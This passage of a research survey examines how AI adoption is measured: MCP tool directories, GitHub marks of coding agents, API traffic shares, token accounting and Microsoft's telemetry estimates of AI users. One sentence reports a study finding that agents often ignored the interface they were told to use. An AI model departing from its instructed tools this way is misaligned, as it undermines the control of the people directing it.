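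| Stein | GitHub and Smithery, with tools named in the description | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Cohere | Seven directories | 123,069 | 696,291 |
| Tang and colleagues | Source code from 17 marketplaces | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |

Many of these tools duplicate one another. Tang and colleagues sorted about 953,000 tools into 58,915 distinct capabilities, an average of 16 tools per capability. For example, they found 18 tools from different servers that send an email through Gmail.

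Some servers are also copies of others. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 7,508 MCP projects and inspected a sample of pairs by hand. Among the pairs that looked most alike, 60% were copies by one measure of similarity and 85% by another. A rising tool count can therefore partly reflect duplication, though these figures don't give the share of all servers that are copies. Ten developers owned 2.6% of the projects but accounted for 27.6% of the tools the researchers extracted.

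### Private and remote servers

Public directories may miss many of the tools that connect agents to companies' most sensitive systems. A company that builds a refund tool for its own agent, for example, has little reason to publish it. Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, explain why companies may still want MCP servers for internal use. In their example, an agent queries a customer database. If the agent types commands directly, it has access to the administrator's password and could delete records. An MCP server can hide the password from the agent and allow only queries that read data.

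Download counts also miss remote servers, which run on the vendor's computers and which users reach through a web address without installing anything. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) instead examined configuration files in public software projects, which list the servers that a project's agents should connect to. It matched 5,975 of the 9,200 entries it found to known servers. An entry is better evidence of adoption than a download, because a developer has chosen the server for a particular project. But it doesn't show that an agent called the server, and the data don't cover private projects.

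### Agents that don't need published tools

Coding agents usually come with built-in tools for editing files and running commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. Language models are trained on millions of shell commands, so an agent can often do a job with these tools, without an MCP server.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent programs on a six-step task that included editing a file on GitHub and submitting the change for review. Two of the programs can't use MCP, but they completed every run. The paper also found that agents frequently ignored the interface they were supposed to use, so even an installed MCP server may go unused.

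Records of real work show the same pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers agreed to share. Of the nearly 2 million tool calls in those sessions, more than 45% were shell commands and 1.4% went to MCP servers that users had installed. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines 28.5 million tool calls by agents running on GitHub's own computers. File operations made up 39.9% of those calls and shell commands 37.4%.

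The MCP share can be much higher outside programming. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes workshops for curators of biological databases, where a single MCP server for looking up scientific terms received 13% of 5,816 tool calls, while the shell received 47%. The data cover only 153 session files, so they are better evidence that the share varies than of what is typical outside programming.

The shell's share of calls may understate its role. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) points out that an agent can bundle many repeated operations into one shell command, while separate tools would need a call for each operation.

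Agents can also write their own tools. To rename 500 files, an agent might write a short script, run it once and delete it, so the script would not appear in any public directory. Stein acknowledges that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents routinely build what they need.

Stein suggests also tracking skills, which are files of written instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job. A skill for preparing tax returns shows the intended work more specifically than a shell, which can be used for almost anything. For *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) started with 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub projects and kept 887,568 that were usable, work-related and in English. They measured how closely the skills' descriptions resembled O\*NET tasks. The scores matched estimates of what AI can do more closely than they matched data on what people ask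 chatbots to do. Among occupations that require at least a master's degree, higher-paying ones tended to have lower scores.

Lee and colleagues treat a skill file as evidence that someone has delegated a task to AI. That is plausible for files people wrote for their own work, but some people publish skills to demonstrate what agents can do. A public file also doesn't show whether or how often an agent has followed it.

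## How much new software is written with AI, and how can that be counted?

Many developers now use AI to write software, including the tools they publish for agents. Researchers can see part of this work because public projects on GitHub keep a full history of their code. Each entry in that history is a commit, a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a short message. Developers often group commits into a pull request to ask a project's maintainers to accept the changes. Researchers count AI-written software by training a classifier to recognise AI-written code, searching for developers' statements that they used AI, or looking for marks that coding agents leave, such as a co-author line in a commit message.

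### Recognising AI-written code

To train a classifier, researchers need code whose authorship they already know. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, started with human-written Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. Most dated from 2018, before AI models could write useful code. For the AI-written examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from that description. Using two models kept the original's purpose while making the new version less likely to copy its style.

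Daniotti and colleagues used a classifier that would rate an unseen AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than an unseen human-written one about 96% of the time. They applied it to 5 million functions from more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers in six countries between 2019 and 2024.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the US, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025). In an earlier version of the study, the estimates were 15.4% for Russia and 11.7% for China. The estimate for China is less certain because many Chinese developers use Gitee rather than GitHub.

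To link AI use to output, the researchers compared each US developer's commits across quarters, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase in commits came entirely from experienced developers, whose commits rose 6.2%. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no statistically significant gain.

The comparison removes fixed differences between developers, but someone who starts an ambitious project may both write more code and turn to AI for help. More commits also don't necessarily mean better software. Classification errors, however, tend to make the estimated effect too small. The earlier version of the study tested the years before AI coding tools, when any code the classifier flagged as AI-written was a false positive. Flagged code did not predict output in those years, so a quirk of the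 classifier is less likely to explain the link between AI use and output.

The data end two months before Anthropic launched Claude Code, so the 29% mostly reflects chatbots and autocomplete. Running the same classifier on newer code could be misleading, because Daniotti and colleagues found that it was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models until they retrained it.

Suppose the true share of AI-written code rises from 30% to 40%, but the classifier's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% because newer models write differently. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of human code throughout, the observed share rises only from 30.5% to 31%. As with help pages, correcting for this requires new estimates of both error rates. The false-alarm rate is especially hard to update because there is rarely proof that a person wrote a given piece of code from 2026.

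### What developers admit

Some developers say in a comment or commit message that AI helped them. One warned colleagues, "do not trust GitHub Copilot. It may use z as up axis". In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected that comment and 1,291 other admissions from 156 projects.

The study's sample of more than 250,000 projects was the pool before filtering. Its February 2024 search covered only the 14,785 projects that remained, and only mentions of ChatGPT and Copilot. Admissions of AI use therefore appeared in 1.1% of the projects searched, rather than 0.06%. One project supplied 1,008 of the 1,292 admissions because its commit messages included pull request summaries that Copilot had written.

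For *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) ran 480 searches of Python and JavaScript files for phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT". They found 35,361 code comments, dated from December 2022 to March 2026, in 12,962 projects.

Both totals are best read as minimums, because a developer who accepts an AI suggestion without mentioning it leaves nothing to find. The searches also miss any tool or phrase that isn't on their lists. GitHub returns at most 1,000 files per search, so Al Mujahid and colleagues lost the most results for the most common phrases. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, add that developers may disclose AI use mainly where they consider it acceptable, which would make their admissions a biased sample of what they use AI for.

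False matches, such as comments crediting a human programmer named Claude, inflate the count. Al Mujahid and colleagues discarded 173 false matches, about a quarter of the comments they read, while collecting 500 genuine ones to label by hand. If that rate held for all 35,361 comments, about 9,000 would be false. The total still very likely underestimates AI use, because so much of it goes unrecorded.

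AI tools, rather than developers, write many apparent admissions of AI use. Tufano and colleagues found 32,651 commits, pull requests and issues that seemed to describe help from Copilot, and could classify 93% of them from standard text that the tool inserts. In 21,933 cases, Copilot had written the description of a pull request, which doesn't show who wrote the code.

### Marks that coding agents leave

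Coding agents automatically mark much of their work, but in different ways. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub for these marks in October 2025. About 2.7 million commits listed an Anthropic address for Claude as co-author, while only 305 listed the address of OpenAI's agent, Codex. Checking only co-author lines would have missed nearly all of Codex's work, because 2.1 million results came from branches (separate lines of work within a project) whose names began with "codex/".

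In addition to the wider census of agent tools, Stein checked whether AI had helped write each MCP server. Any one of four kinds of evidence was enough:

- a co-author line that names an AI tool
- a configuration file for a coding agent, such as CLAUDE.md
- a commit or pull request from an agent's own account
- a mention of an AI tool in a commit message or pull request.

To measure the trend, Stein counted only evidence of AI use from a project's first 30 days, so that servers written by hand and later maintained with AI would not be included. The AI-assisted share of new servers rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude was the main tool for 69% of the servers with such evidence.

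Part of this rise probably reflects a change in tools rather than in how many developers used AI. Claude Code launched in February 2025, a month after the series begins. A developer who pasted in code from a chatbot in January 2025 would usually have left no mark of AI use, but could leave several by using Claude Code a year later.

Mentions of AI tools are also weak evidence, because a commit message about fixing a server's set-up for Claude Code users could count as AI use even if a person wrote every line. Stein acknowledges that mentions carry the highest risk of false matches. Mentions were the most common evidence in a check of 197 projects, appearing in 37 of the 55 projects with any mark of AI use.

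### A text detector finds different projects

Stein used those 197 projects to estimate how much AI help the marks miss. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, assessed each project's README, the document that introduces it.

| | Agent marks | No agent marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| README flagged as AI-written | 24 | 61 | 85 |
| README not flagged | 31 | 81 | 112 |
| Total | 55 | 142 | 197 |

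The marks appeared in 24 of the 85 projects that Pangram flagged (28.2%) and in 31 of the 112 that it did not (27.7%). Because the rates are nearly equal, the 28.2% can't be read as the share of AI-assisted projects that the marks catch. The two methods agreed on 53.3% of projects, and chance alone would produce agreement on 53.0%, so in this sample knowing one result gives almost no information about the other.

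This is possible because Pangram classifies the prose in one document, while the marks indicate whether a coding agent helped with the programming. A developer can write code by hand and ask ChatGPT for the README, or let an agent write the code and write the README themselves. If Pangram is right, the 61 projects in the top row involved AI help that left no mark. But the 28.2% can't be used to scale up Stein's results, because dividing 62% by 0.282 would imply that AI helped write 220% of new servers.

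### From one commit in twenty to three projects in four

Estimates for GitHub as a whole depend heavily on which projects researchers include. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 128,018 active projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. By 21 February 2026, between 22% and 29% showed signs of a coding agent. In a hand-checked sample of about 400 commits with these signs, only eight were clear false positives.

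In April, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) repeated their analysis and added 12,794 projects created after August 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* reports signs of coding agents in 72% to 76% of the new projects, compared with 26% to 33% of the older ones.

The lower figure of 72% counts the 7,680 new projects with agent files and another 1,510 with only marked commits or pull requests. Only 73% of the projects with agent files also had marked commits. For the higher figure, the researchers assumed that commit marks miss the same proportion of agent users among projects without files, which raises the 1,510 to about 2,062.

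The selection rules may inflate both figures. A new project has to reach 100 commits within months to qualify, and agents make that easier. But the researchers also suspect that agents wrote many of the commits without an AI mark. The median unmarked commit added 29 lines in new projects and 10 in older ones, and they consider such a large increase implausible for people working alone.

Marks of AI use are much rarer in the software that other programs rely on most. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 projects behind widely used packages. In those projects, the share of commits with declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

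Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, published the most recent estimate across GitHub. As of 1 December 2026, 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests carried an agent's mark.

| What researchers counted | Date | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US developers, using a classifier | End of 2024 | 29% |
| New MCP servers | February 2026 | 62% |
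| Older GitHub projects | April 2026 | 26–33% |
| New GitHub projects | April 2026 | 72–76% |
| Commits to critical packages | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| Recent public pull requests | December 2026 | 17.8% |

Much of the spread in estimates arises because some count projects and others count commits. If one of a project's 500 commits is marked as involving an agent, the project counts as one that uses agents, even though only 0.2% of its commits are marked. The evidence that most new, active public projects use coding agents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that agents write most of their code.

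Amplifying's estimates also vary a lot. *Agent Trends* gave 32.5% for late September, and *State of the Coding Agent Market* gave 21% for early November. With almost 2,000 pull requests in the December sample, random error is only about two percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the drop. But the most recent pull requests cover only one moment on GitHub, when a few very active accounts could shift the result.

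Amplifying's running total of commits and pull requests by agents grew by about 5% between the November and December reports, from 214.1 million to 225.8 million. This isn't firm evidence of growth, because Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* notes that some large counts can vary by 30% to 40% between runs. Together, the samples suggest that agents visibly contribute to between a sixth and a third of public pull requests.

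### Settings that add or remove marks

A software company can change the number of marks without any change in how people use AI. In March 2026 Microsoft added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that adds a line naming Copilot as a co-author. Microsoft turned the setting on by default in April. According to heise online's *WTF*, the line was meant to appear whenever a Copilot feature contributed to a change, even if it only completed some code. But It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that it also appeared when developers had disabled Copilot. Microsoft then reversed the change to the default. A chart of Copilot's co-author lines could therefore show a surge that spring even if nobody used Copilot more.

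Other settings and practices can also hide AI use. Developers can stop Claude Code from signing commits, and some agents, such as OpenCode, may not sign them at all. Maintainers often squash a pull request's commits into one, which can remove the co-author lines. Developers can also keep an agent's configuration files out of the public project. Robbes and colleagues found that 12% of new projects had no public agent files but named an agent's file in their list of files to leave out.

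### Private code

None of these studies had access to companies' private code. Daniotti and colleagues note that their 29% figure is close to the shares Microsoft and Amazon reported for their own code. This is some evidence that public Python code was a reasonable guide to private code at the end of 2024, though companies may count AI-written code differently.

The new projects of 2026 are probably a worse guide. Robbes and colleagues found that the great majority of those that used agents were about AI, particularly agents and coding tools. A few developers were also extremely active, and one created more projects with signs of coding agents than Microsoft did.

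## What does API traffic show?

Software with AI features usually calls a model each time someone uses one, and the companies that handle those calls keep records for billing and debugging. The records cover private software as well as public projects, and they show how much the software uses AI, which help pages and app code can't. But each company records only its own part of the exchange, and most of what outsiders know comes from summaries the companies choose to publish.

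### Who can see an API call

When the shopper complains about the broken kettle, the help-desk vendor's server can send the message directly to the company that runs the model. It can also send it through a router, which gives developers access to many companies' models from one account, or through a cloud reseller. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their own clouds. When the model generates a refund request, the vendor's software calls another company's payment service.

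| Company | What it can record | What it usually can't link to the call |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompt, the reply, any tool the model requested and the account that pays | The clerk or shopper involved, and the vendor's use of rival models |
| Router | The model chosen, the size of each request and the account, across many providers | Requests that the same developer sends directly to a provider |
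| Cloud reseller | Use of the models it sells, alongside the customer's other cloud services | Use of the same models through other channels |
| Service that receives the tool call | The action, the account and whether the action succeeded | The original prompt, and what the agent did in other software |

The vendor can join these records because its own software made every call, but the other companies usually have no shared identifier. The software might call the model four times to resolve the complaint, once for each of three tools and once for the final reply. The provider's log then has four rows and the payment service's log has one, and nothing in either log links these rows to the same kettle.

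Adding the companies' totals creates further errors. A request through a router appears in both the router's log and the provider's, so the sum counts it twice. A vendor that uses two providers is also counted twice, as a customer of each. Conversely, the help-desk vendor may have a single account with a provider even though hundreds of firms use its agent.

### How Anthropic labels records without publishing them

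*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examines one million API records from August 2025, drawn at random from customers who account for about half of Anthropic's first-party API use (traffic that comes directly to Anthropic rather than through a reseller). The remaining customers may use Claude differently.

API records can contain trade secrets and personal details, so the researchers used an automated system to analyse them. A Claude model reads each anonymised record and picks the O\*NET task that fits best. The system also groups similar requests into categories it creates, such as debugging web applications. Anthropic publishes only the totals for groups above a minimum size. For conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, the system drops any group with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. The categories it creates need at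 least 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

This protects customers, but it can hide rare and important uses. If the five-account minimum also applies to API records, a task that only four hospitals use will be missing from the published data, even if those hospitals make a million calls a day. Outside researchers can reanalyse the totals but can't check the labels against the original text.

The labels also depend on which model assigns them. Appel and colleagues labelled the same August Claude.ai conversations with two versions of Claude. The older version classed 45% as automation and the newer one 49%. Switching the labelling model between reports could therefore look like a change in how people work.

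### What the 77% automation figure measures

Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation, while the split on Claude.ai was nearly even. In automation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth or returns only to give feedback. In augmentation, the user learns from the model, refines work with it, or asks it to check something.

The 77% figure describes the form of each exchange with Claude, but not what happens to the answer afterward. If help-desk software asks Claude for a draft reply and a clerk rewrites it before sending, the API record still looks like full delegation because it contains only one instruction and one answer. Each API record is also a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, whereas the Claude.ai figures count whole conversations. The 77% is good evidence that businesses mostly send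 Claude self-contained jobs, but much weaker evidence of how much work goes ahead without human review. Anthropic examined that question in a separate study of risk and autonomy in tool calls.

The report also found more automation than augmentation in 97.9% of the tasks in its API traffic data. The privacy filter may inflate this figure, because the researchers counted any hidden category as zero. Suppose a task has 40 records, of which 16 hand over the whole task and eight each involve learning, refining and checking. If the filter hides categories with fewer than 15 records, only the 16 remain visible. The task then counts as mostly automation, although 24 of its 40 records were augmentation.

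### Coding dominates, and office work is growing

Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 44% of the API records, compared with 36% of Claude.ai conversations. Office and administrative tasks came second, at about 10%. Education made up 12.3% of use on Claude.ai but only 3.6% through the API, probably because students tend to use the chat interface rather than write programs. About 5% of API traffic involved developing and testing AI systems.

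API use was also highly concentrated, with the least common 80% of tasks accounting for only 10.5% of it. One reason may be that businesses struggle to give the model the information it needs. Tasks with twice as much input had only about 30% more output, and Appel and colleagues infer that complex work often requires a lot of background material. A coding agent can find most of what it needs in one folder, while a sales strategy may depend on things only the account manager knows. If this explanation is right, better models alone would not spread AI evenly across a company's work.

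An update by Anthropic (2026) repeats the analysis with data from November 2025, and automation remained dominant in API traffic.

| Share of API records | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 28% | 32% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 44% | 46% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 10% | 13% |

Correcting errors in software was the most common single task, accounting for one in ten records. Anthropic interprets the rise in office work as a sign that businesses are automating routine jobs such as managing email and processing documents. That is plausible, but the data cover only two months, and a few large customers could produce a three-point change.

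Over the same period, the share of Claude.ai conversations involving computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% in March 2025 to 34% in November. This drop and the rise in the API share are consistent with programmers moving from the chat window to coding tools that call the API. Shares can't confirm that move, though, because coding's share of Claude.ai would also fall if programmers stayed and many students joined.

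### What a router shows about many models at once

Anthropic's data cover only Claude, but a router's records allow comparisons between providers. OpenRouter, which offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers, has published the largest study of this kind. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. The researchers work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

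The study used metadata such as the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the model called a tool, without access to prompts or replies. To find out what people were doing, it relied on labels for about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Google's text classifier assigned the labels after reading at most the first 1,000 characters. This makes the labels less reliable for agents, whose requests often begin with long standard instructions. If someone used a coding agent to write a letter, the request could still count as programming.

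Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. They also report that consistent labels began only in May 2025, which makes the starting figure doubtful.

Programming's share of traffic also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or requests, because programming prompts were three to four times as long as general-purpose ones. If programming accounts for half of all tokens and the other requests are as long as typical general-purpose ones, it accounts for only 20% to 25% of requests.

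The paper also charts a growing share of tokens from requests in which the model called a tool, but gives no percentage. This measure is stricter than counting requests in which a tool was available.

OpenRouter infers geography from billing addresses, so an app company that pays from Singapore counts as Asian wherever its users live. Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31% over the study period. The paper's discussion calls this a share of "token demand", but Asia's share of tokens may be different because customers in different regions may choose models with very different prices.

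Routers are most useful to developers who want to compare models or switch between them. Large companies can buy directly from a provider, and hobbyists can run small models on their own computers, so OpenRouter's data miss much of both groups. Over half of the tokens for open-weight models, which anyone can download, went to roleplay and storytelling. Promotions can also change the mix of uses quickly. When some consumer apps offered an xAI model for free, the model's traffic shifted from mostly programming towards a broader range of uses. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter "representative" early in the paper, but they describe it more accurately in their limitations section as a partial view.

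The router has grown since then. The investment research firm Sacra, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates its 2026 traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month, more than twice the study's entire dataset. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), based on OpenRouter's public rankings in April, finds that expensive models receive most of the spending but not most of the tokens, so a chart of the leading models would look quite different if it measured dollars instead of tokens.

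Price is only weakly related to use in both Anthropic's and OpenRouter's data. Among otherwise similar tasks in Anthropic's API records, a 10% lower cost was associated with about 3% more use. Across models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Neither result shows what would happen if AI became cheaper for everyone, because both compare different tasks or models rather than tracking use before and after a price cut.

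### What the receiving service sees

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track projects and store documents. It also runs a remote MCP server that lets agents read and change those records. Download counts don't include remote servers, but Atlassian can count every call to its own.

By its own figures, Atlassian receives more than five million tool calls every working day from over one million monthly users, or roughly five calls a day per monthly user. Nearly a third of the calls write something, such as a new task or a status update, which implies about 1.6 million changes a day. Atlassian also reports that 44% of the users are outside software teams.

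These figures are better evidence of what agents do than Stein's download data, in which action tools made up 65% of installs. Atlassian's lower share of writes doesn't contradict Stein's data, because Atlassian's figure covers one product and an agent may read several documents before changing one.

Atlassian knows which account made a change and can let administrators see what connected agents are doing. It can't tell from a tool call alone what the user asked for, or whether the agent then emailed the result to a customer. Its published figures also don't include how many of the writes a person approved first.

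### Tokens, calls or customers

Suppose a provider has 100 deployments, each a separate piece of software that calls the provider's model. Ten are coding agents that each make 1,000 calls a day, and 90 are customer support bots that each make 20. A coding call uses 20,000 tokens on average, and a support call uses 2,000.

| Unit | Coding | Support | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 10 | 90 | 10% |
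| Calls per day | 10,000 | 1,800 | 85% |
| Tokens per day | 200 million | 3.6 million | 98% |

The first share measures how widely each use has spread, the second how often software calls the model, and the third how much text the model processes. A headline such as "coding is 98% of AI use" would be very misleading about which businesses have adopted AI.

Deployments and calls also grow at different rates. If another 90 support bots start up, deployments rise by 90% but calls rise by only 15%. If the ten coding agents each make 20% more calls instead, total calls rise by 17% with no new adopters. Customer or deployment counts are therefore better measures of adoption, ideally with a minimum level of use to exclude abandoned experiments. Calls and tokens measure intensity of use.

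Tokens are a useful measure for companies that sell AI because they determine much of the bill, but they don't measure the value of the work. heise's *Between scaremongering and brochure* makes this criticism of an OpenAI report on AI in companies, noting that OpenAI can measure the tokens customers use but relies on users to report the hours they saved.

### More tokens without more users

A change in how software calls a model can multiply the tokens it uses even if the number of users and their work stay the same. Many agents resend the conversation with every call. Suppose the refund agent starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions and messages, and each step adds 500. Its four calls then contain 3,000, 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500 input tokens, or 15,000 in total.

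Most of that text is repeated. Providers often cache it, storing the processed text and charging less when it appears again. In this example, 10,500 of the input tokens can come from the cache and only 4,500 are new. *Trace as State* (2026) reports cached and uncached input separately in its experiments, using counts from the providers' APIs. A study that counts both would record more than three times as many input tokens for the same refund as one that counts only new tokens.

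Longer reasoning has a similar effect on output. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the API counts in *Trace as State* include those steps in the output. If the agent writes 100 tokens in each of its four calls, one refund takes 400 output tokens. If the vendor switches to a model that first writes 900 tokens of reasoning per call, the same refund takes 4,000. This can raise costs considerably, since output tokens typically cost four to eight times as much as input tokens, according to *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025).

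An agent can also divide a job among sub-agents that each handle one part. If three sub-agents each need their own copy of the 3,000 tokens, they add 9,000 input tokens before doing any work. Sub-agents also make their own calls to the model, so counting calls instead of tokens doesn't solve the problem.

OpenRouter's data suggest that changes of this size are happening. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average reply from about 150 to 400. At those averages, total tokens would almost quadruple even if the number of requests stayed the same.

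### Agents' share of business output in the EU

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents, meaning its Codex and ChatGPT Work products, generated more than half of EU firms' output tokens by the end of September, according to webindia123's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026). Europa Press' *Los agentes ya suponen el 55% del uso de la IA* (2026) gives the figure as 55% and describes it as a share of AI use. The data come from business subscriptions to ChatGPT rather than API traffic.

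A share of tokens can be very different from a share of users. An earlier study found that Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens at organisations outside OpenAI in June 2026 (Virtualization Review, *codex study points to works agentic ai future with some surprises*, 2026), but only about 17% of the active users there used it (Axios, *AI agents are here for real this time*, 2026). If all the Codex users also used ChatGPT, the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average ChatGPT user did with ChatGPT. The EU figure could therefore be right even if most European workers have never used an agent.

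The share also ranged from 22% in Slovenia to 85% in Lithuania. In small countries, a few firms that use coding agents heavily could account for much of that difference.

OpenAI's count of people is more informative about adoption. The number of weekly agent users at small and medium-sized EU businesses rose more than eightfold between early May and 5 October. Some of the increase may come from existing ChatGPT users trying ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July. The total could also still be small if very few people were using agents in May.

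The gap between heavy and ordinary users has also widened. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that firms in the top 10% by AI use generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* defines typical firms as the middle 10%. OpenAI selects the top group by usage each month, so some gap is inevitable, and the firms in the group can change. The increase is still large, but it could be mainly because the top firms moved from chat to agents, which use far more tokens per person.

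## How many people use AI, judging by device and workplace telemetry?

A model provider can see how many tokens an account uses, but usually not how many people use the account. Telemetry from people's devices comes closer to counting users. Unless a user opts out, Windows sends Microsoft records that include visits to AI sites such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and Microsoft uses them to estimate the share of each country's working-age people who use AI. Employers have narrower but more detailed records of how often their staff use a particular tool.

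### From Windows records to a national rate

Misra and colleagues, who developed Microsoft's measure, multiply three numbers:

share of people who use AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

For the first number, they count how many of the users who were active for at least 90 minutes a month visited any of 19 AI tools. The 90 minutes include all activity, so someone who spent 89 minutes on spreadsheets and one minute on ChatGPT would count as an AI user.

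In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, the vast majority of users opt out of sending telemetry. Where a country's opt-in rate (a) is below the global average (A), the researchers blend its observed rate of AI use with the global one:

adjusted rate = (a / A) × observed rate + (1 − a / A) × global rate

Suppose a country has half the average opt-in rate, 40% of its observed users use AI, and the global rate is 20%. Blending the country's observed rate with the global rate gives an adjusted rate of 30%. If the observed rate then rises to 50%, the adjusted rate rises only to 35%. Blending makes noisy estimates more stable, but it also hides part of any real change.

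The second number starts with a count of active Windows devices. If a country has 6 million and Windows runs on 60% of its PCs and tablets, it has about 10 million such devices in total. With 20 million working-age people, that is 0.5 devices per person. Some rich countries have more than one device per person, so the researchers rescale the ratio:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

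If the lowest ratio in the world is 0.02 and the 90th percentile is 1.02, this country's factor is about 0.53. The country with 0.02 devices per person gets the minimum factor, 0.1, as if 10% of its people had a desktop device. The researchers added this minimum to avoid unrealistically low estimates, but it makes the results for the poorest countries depend heavily on a constant they chose.

The third step adds phones, using the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country. If 20% of people use AI on a desktop and mobile and desktop traffic are equal, the method assumes that 20% also use it on a phone. To avoid counting people twice, it subtracts the overlap. It treats desktop and phone use as independent, so the overlap is 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and the total is 36%. But people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on another. If half of the desktop users also used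 it on a phone, the total would be 30%, and if all of them did, it would be 20%. Misra and colleagues expect this problem to cause a slight overestimate, but in this example the error could be as large as 16 percentage points.

Microsoft's public summaries also list internet access among the adjustments, but the published formula has no separate term for it, so it affects the estimates only indirectly, through devices and mobile traffic. The researchers also use internet access to calculate a second rate, the share of people online who use AI. In Zambia, for instance, 12% of working-age people use AI, but 34% of those with internet access do. Across the 15 countries with the least internet access and enough data, an average of 23% of people online use AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. The paper concludes that the main barrier in these countries is access rather than lack of demand. That may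 well be right, but the device minimum could inflate the estimates for poor countries, and dividing by a small online population magnifies any such error.

### Nearly one in five working-age people

In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The rate was 31.3% in the US and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first. Microsoft released a second-quarter edition on 21 September, which put the rate at 18.8% for the world and 33.0% for the US, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

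| Period | World | US | UAE | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% | 64.0% | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 31.3% | 70.1% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 33.0% | 73.3% | 28.8% | 16.2% |

The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The table's latest rate for the UAE, 73.3%, comes from a September 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9. The Chinese report gives 70.1%, which is probably out of date because it matches the previous quarter's figure.

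The world rate rose by 1.5 points and then by 1.0, but the first rise covers a longer time because it compares a six-month period with a three-month one. If each rate is an average over its period, the first rise took about four and a half months and the second took three, so the rate grew by about a third of a point per month both times.

Rankings can also be misleading. In the edition covered by MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), the US stayed in 21st place even though its rate rose by 1.7 points, faster than the world's. Microsoft also stresses the widening gap between the Global North and South, which grew from 10.6 to 12.6 points, though the North's rate was about 1.8 times the South's in all three periods.

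Telemetry can pick up sudden changes that an annual survey would miss. Misra and colleagues found that China's rate rose from 8% to 20% within months of DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, while the US rate stayed at about 25%. The researchers could attribute the rise to DeepSeek because the records identify which tool people visit, although their data for China are incomplete.

The rise in South Korea's rate, from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, is harder to explain. Microsoft attributes the early part of the rise to government policy, models that became much better at Korean, and a craze for AI images in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. All three happened within the same few months, so the telemetry can't separate their effects.

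### What if other people behave differently?

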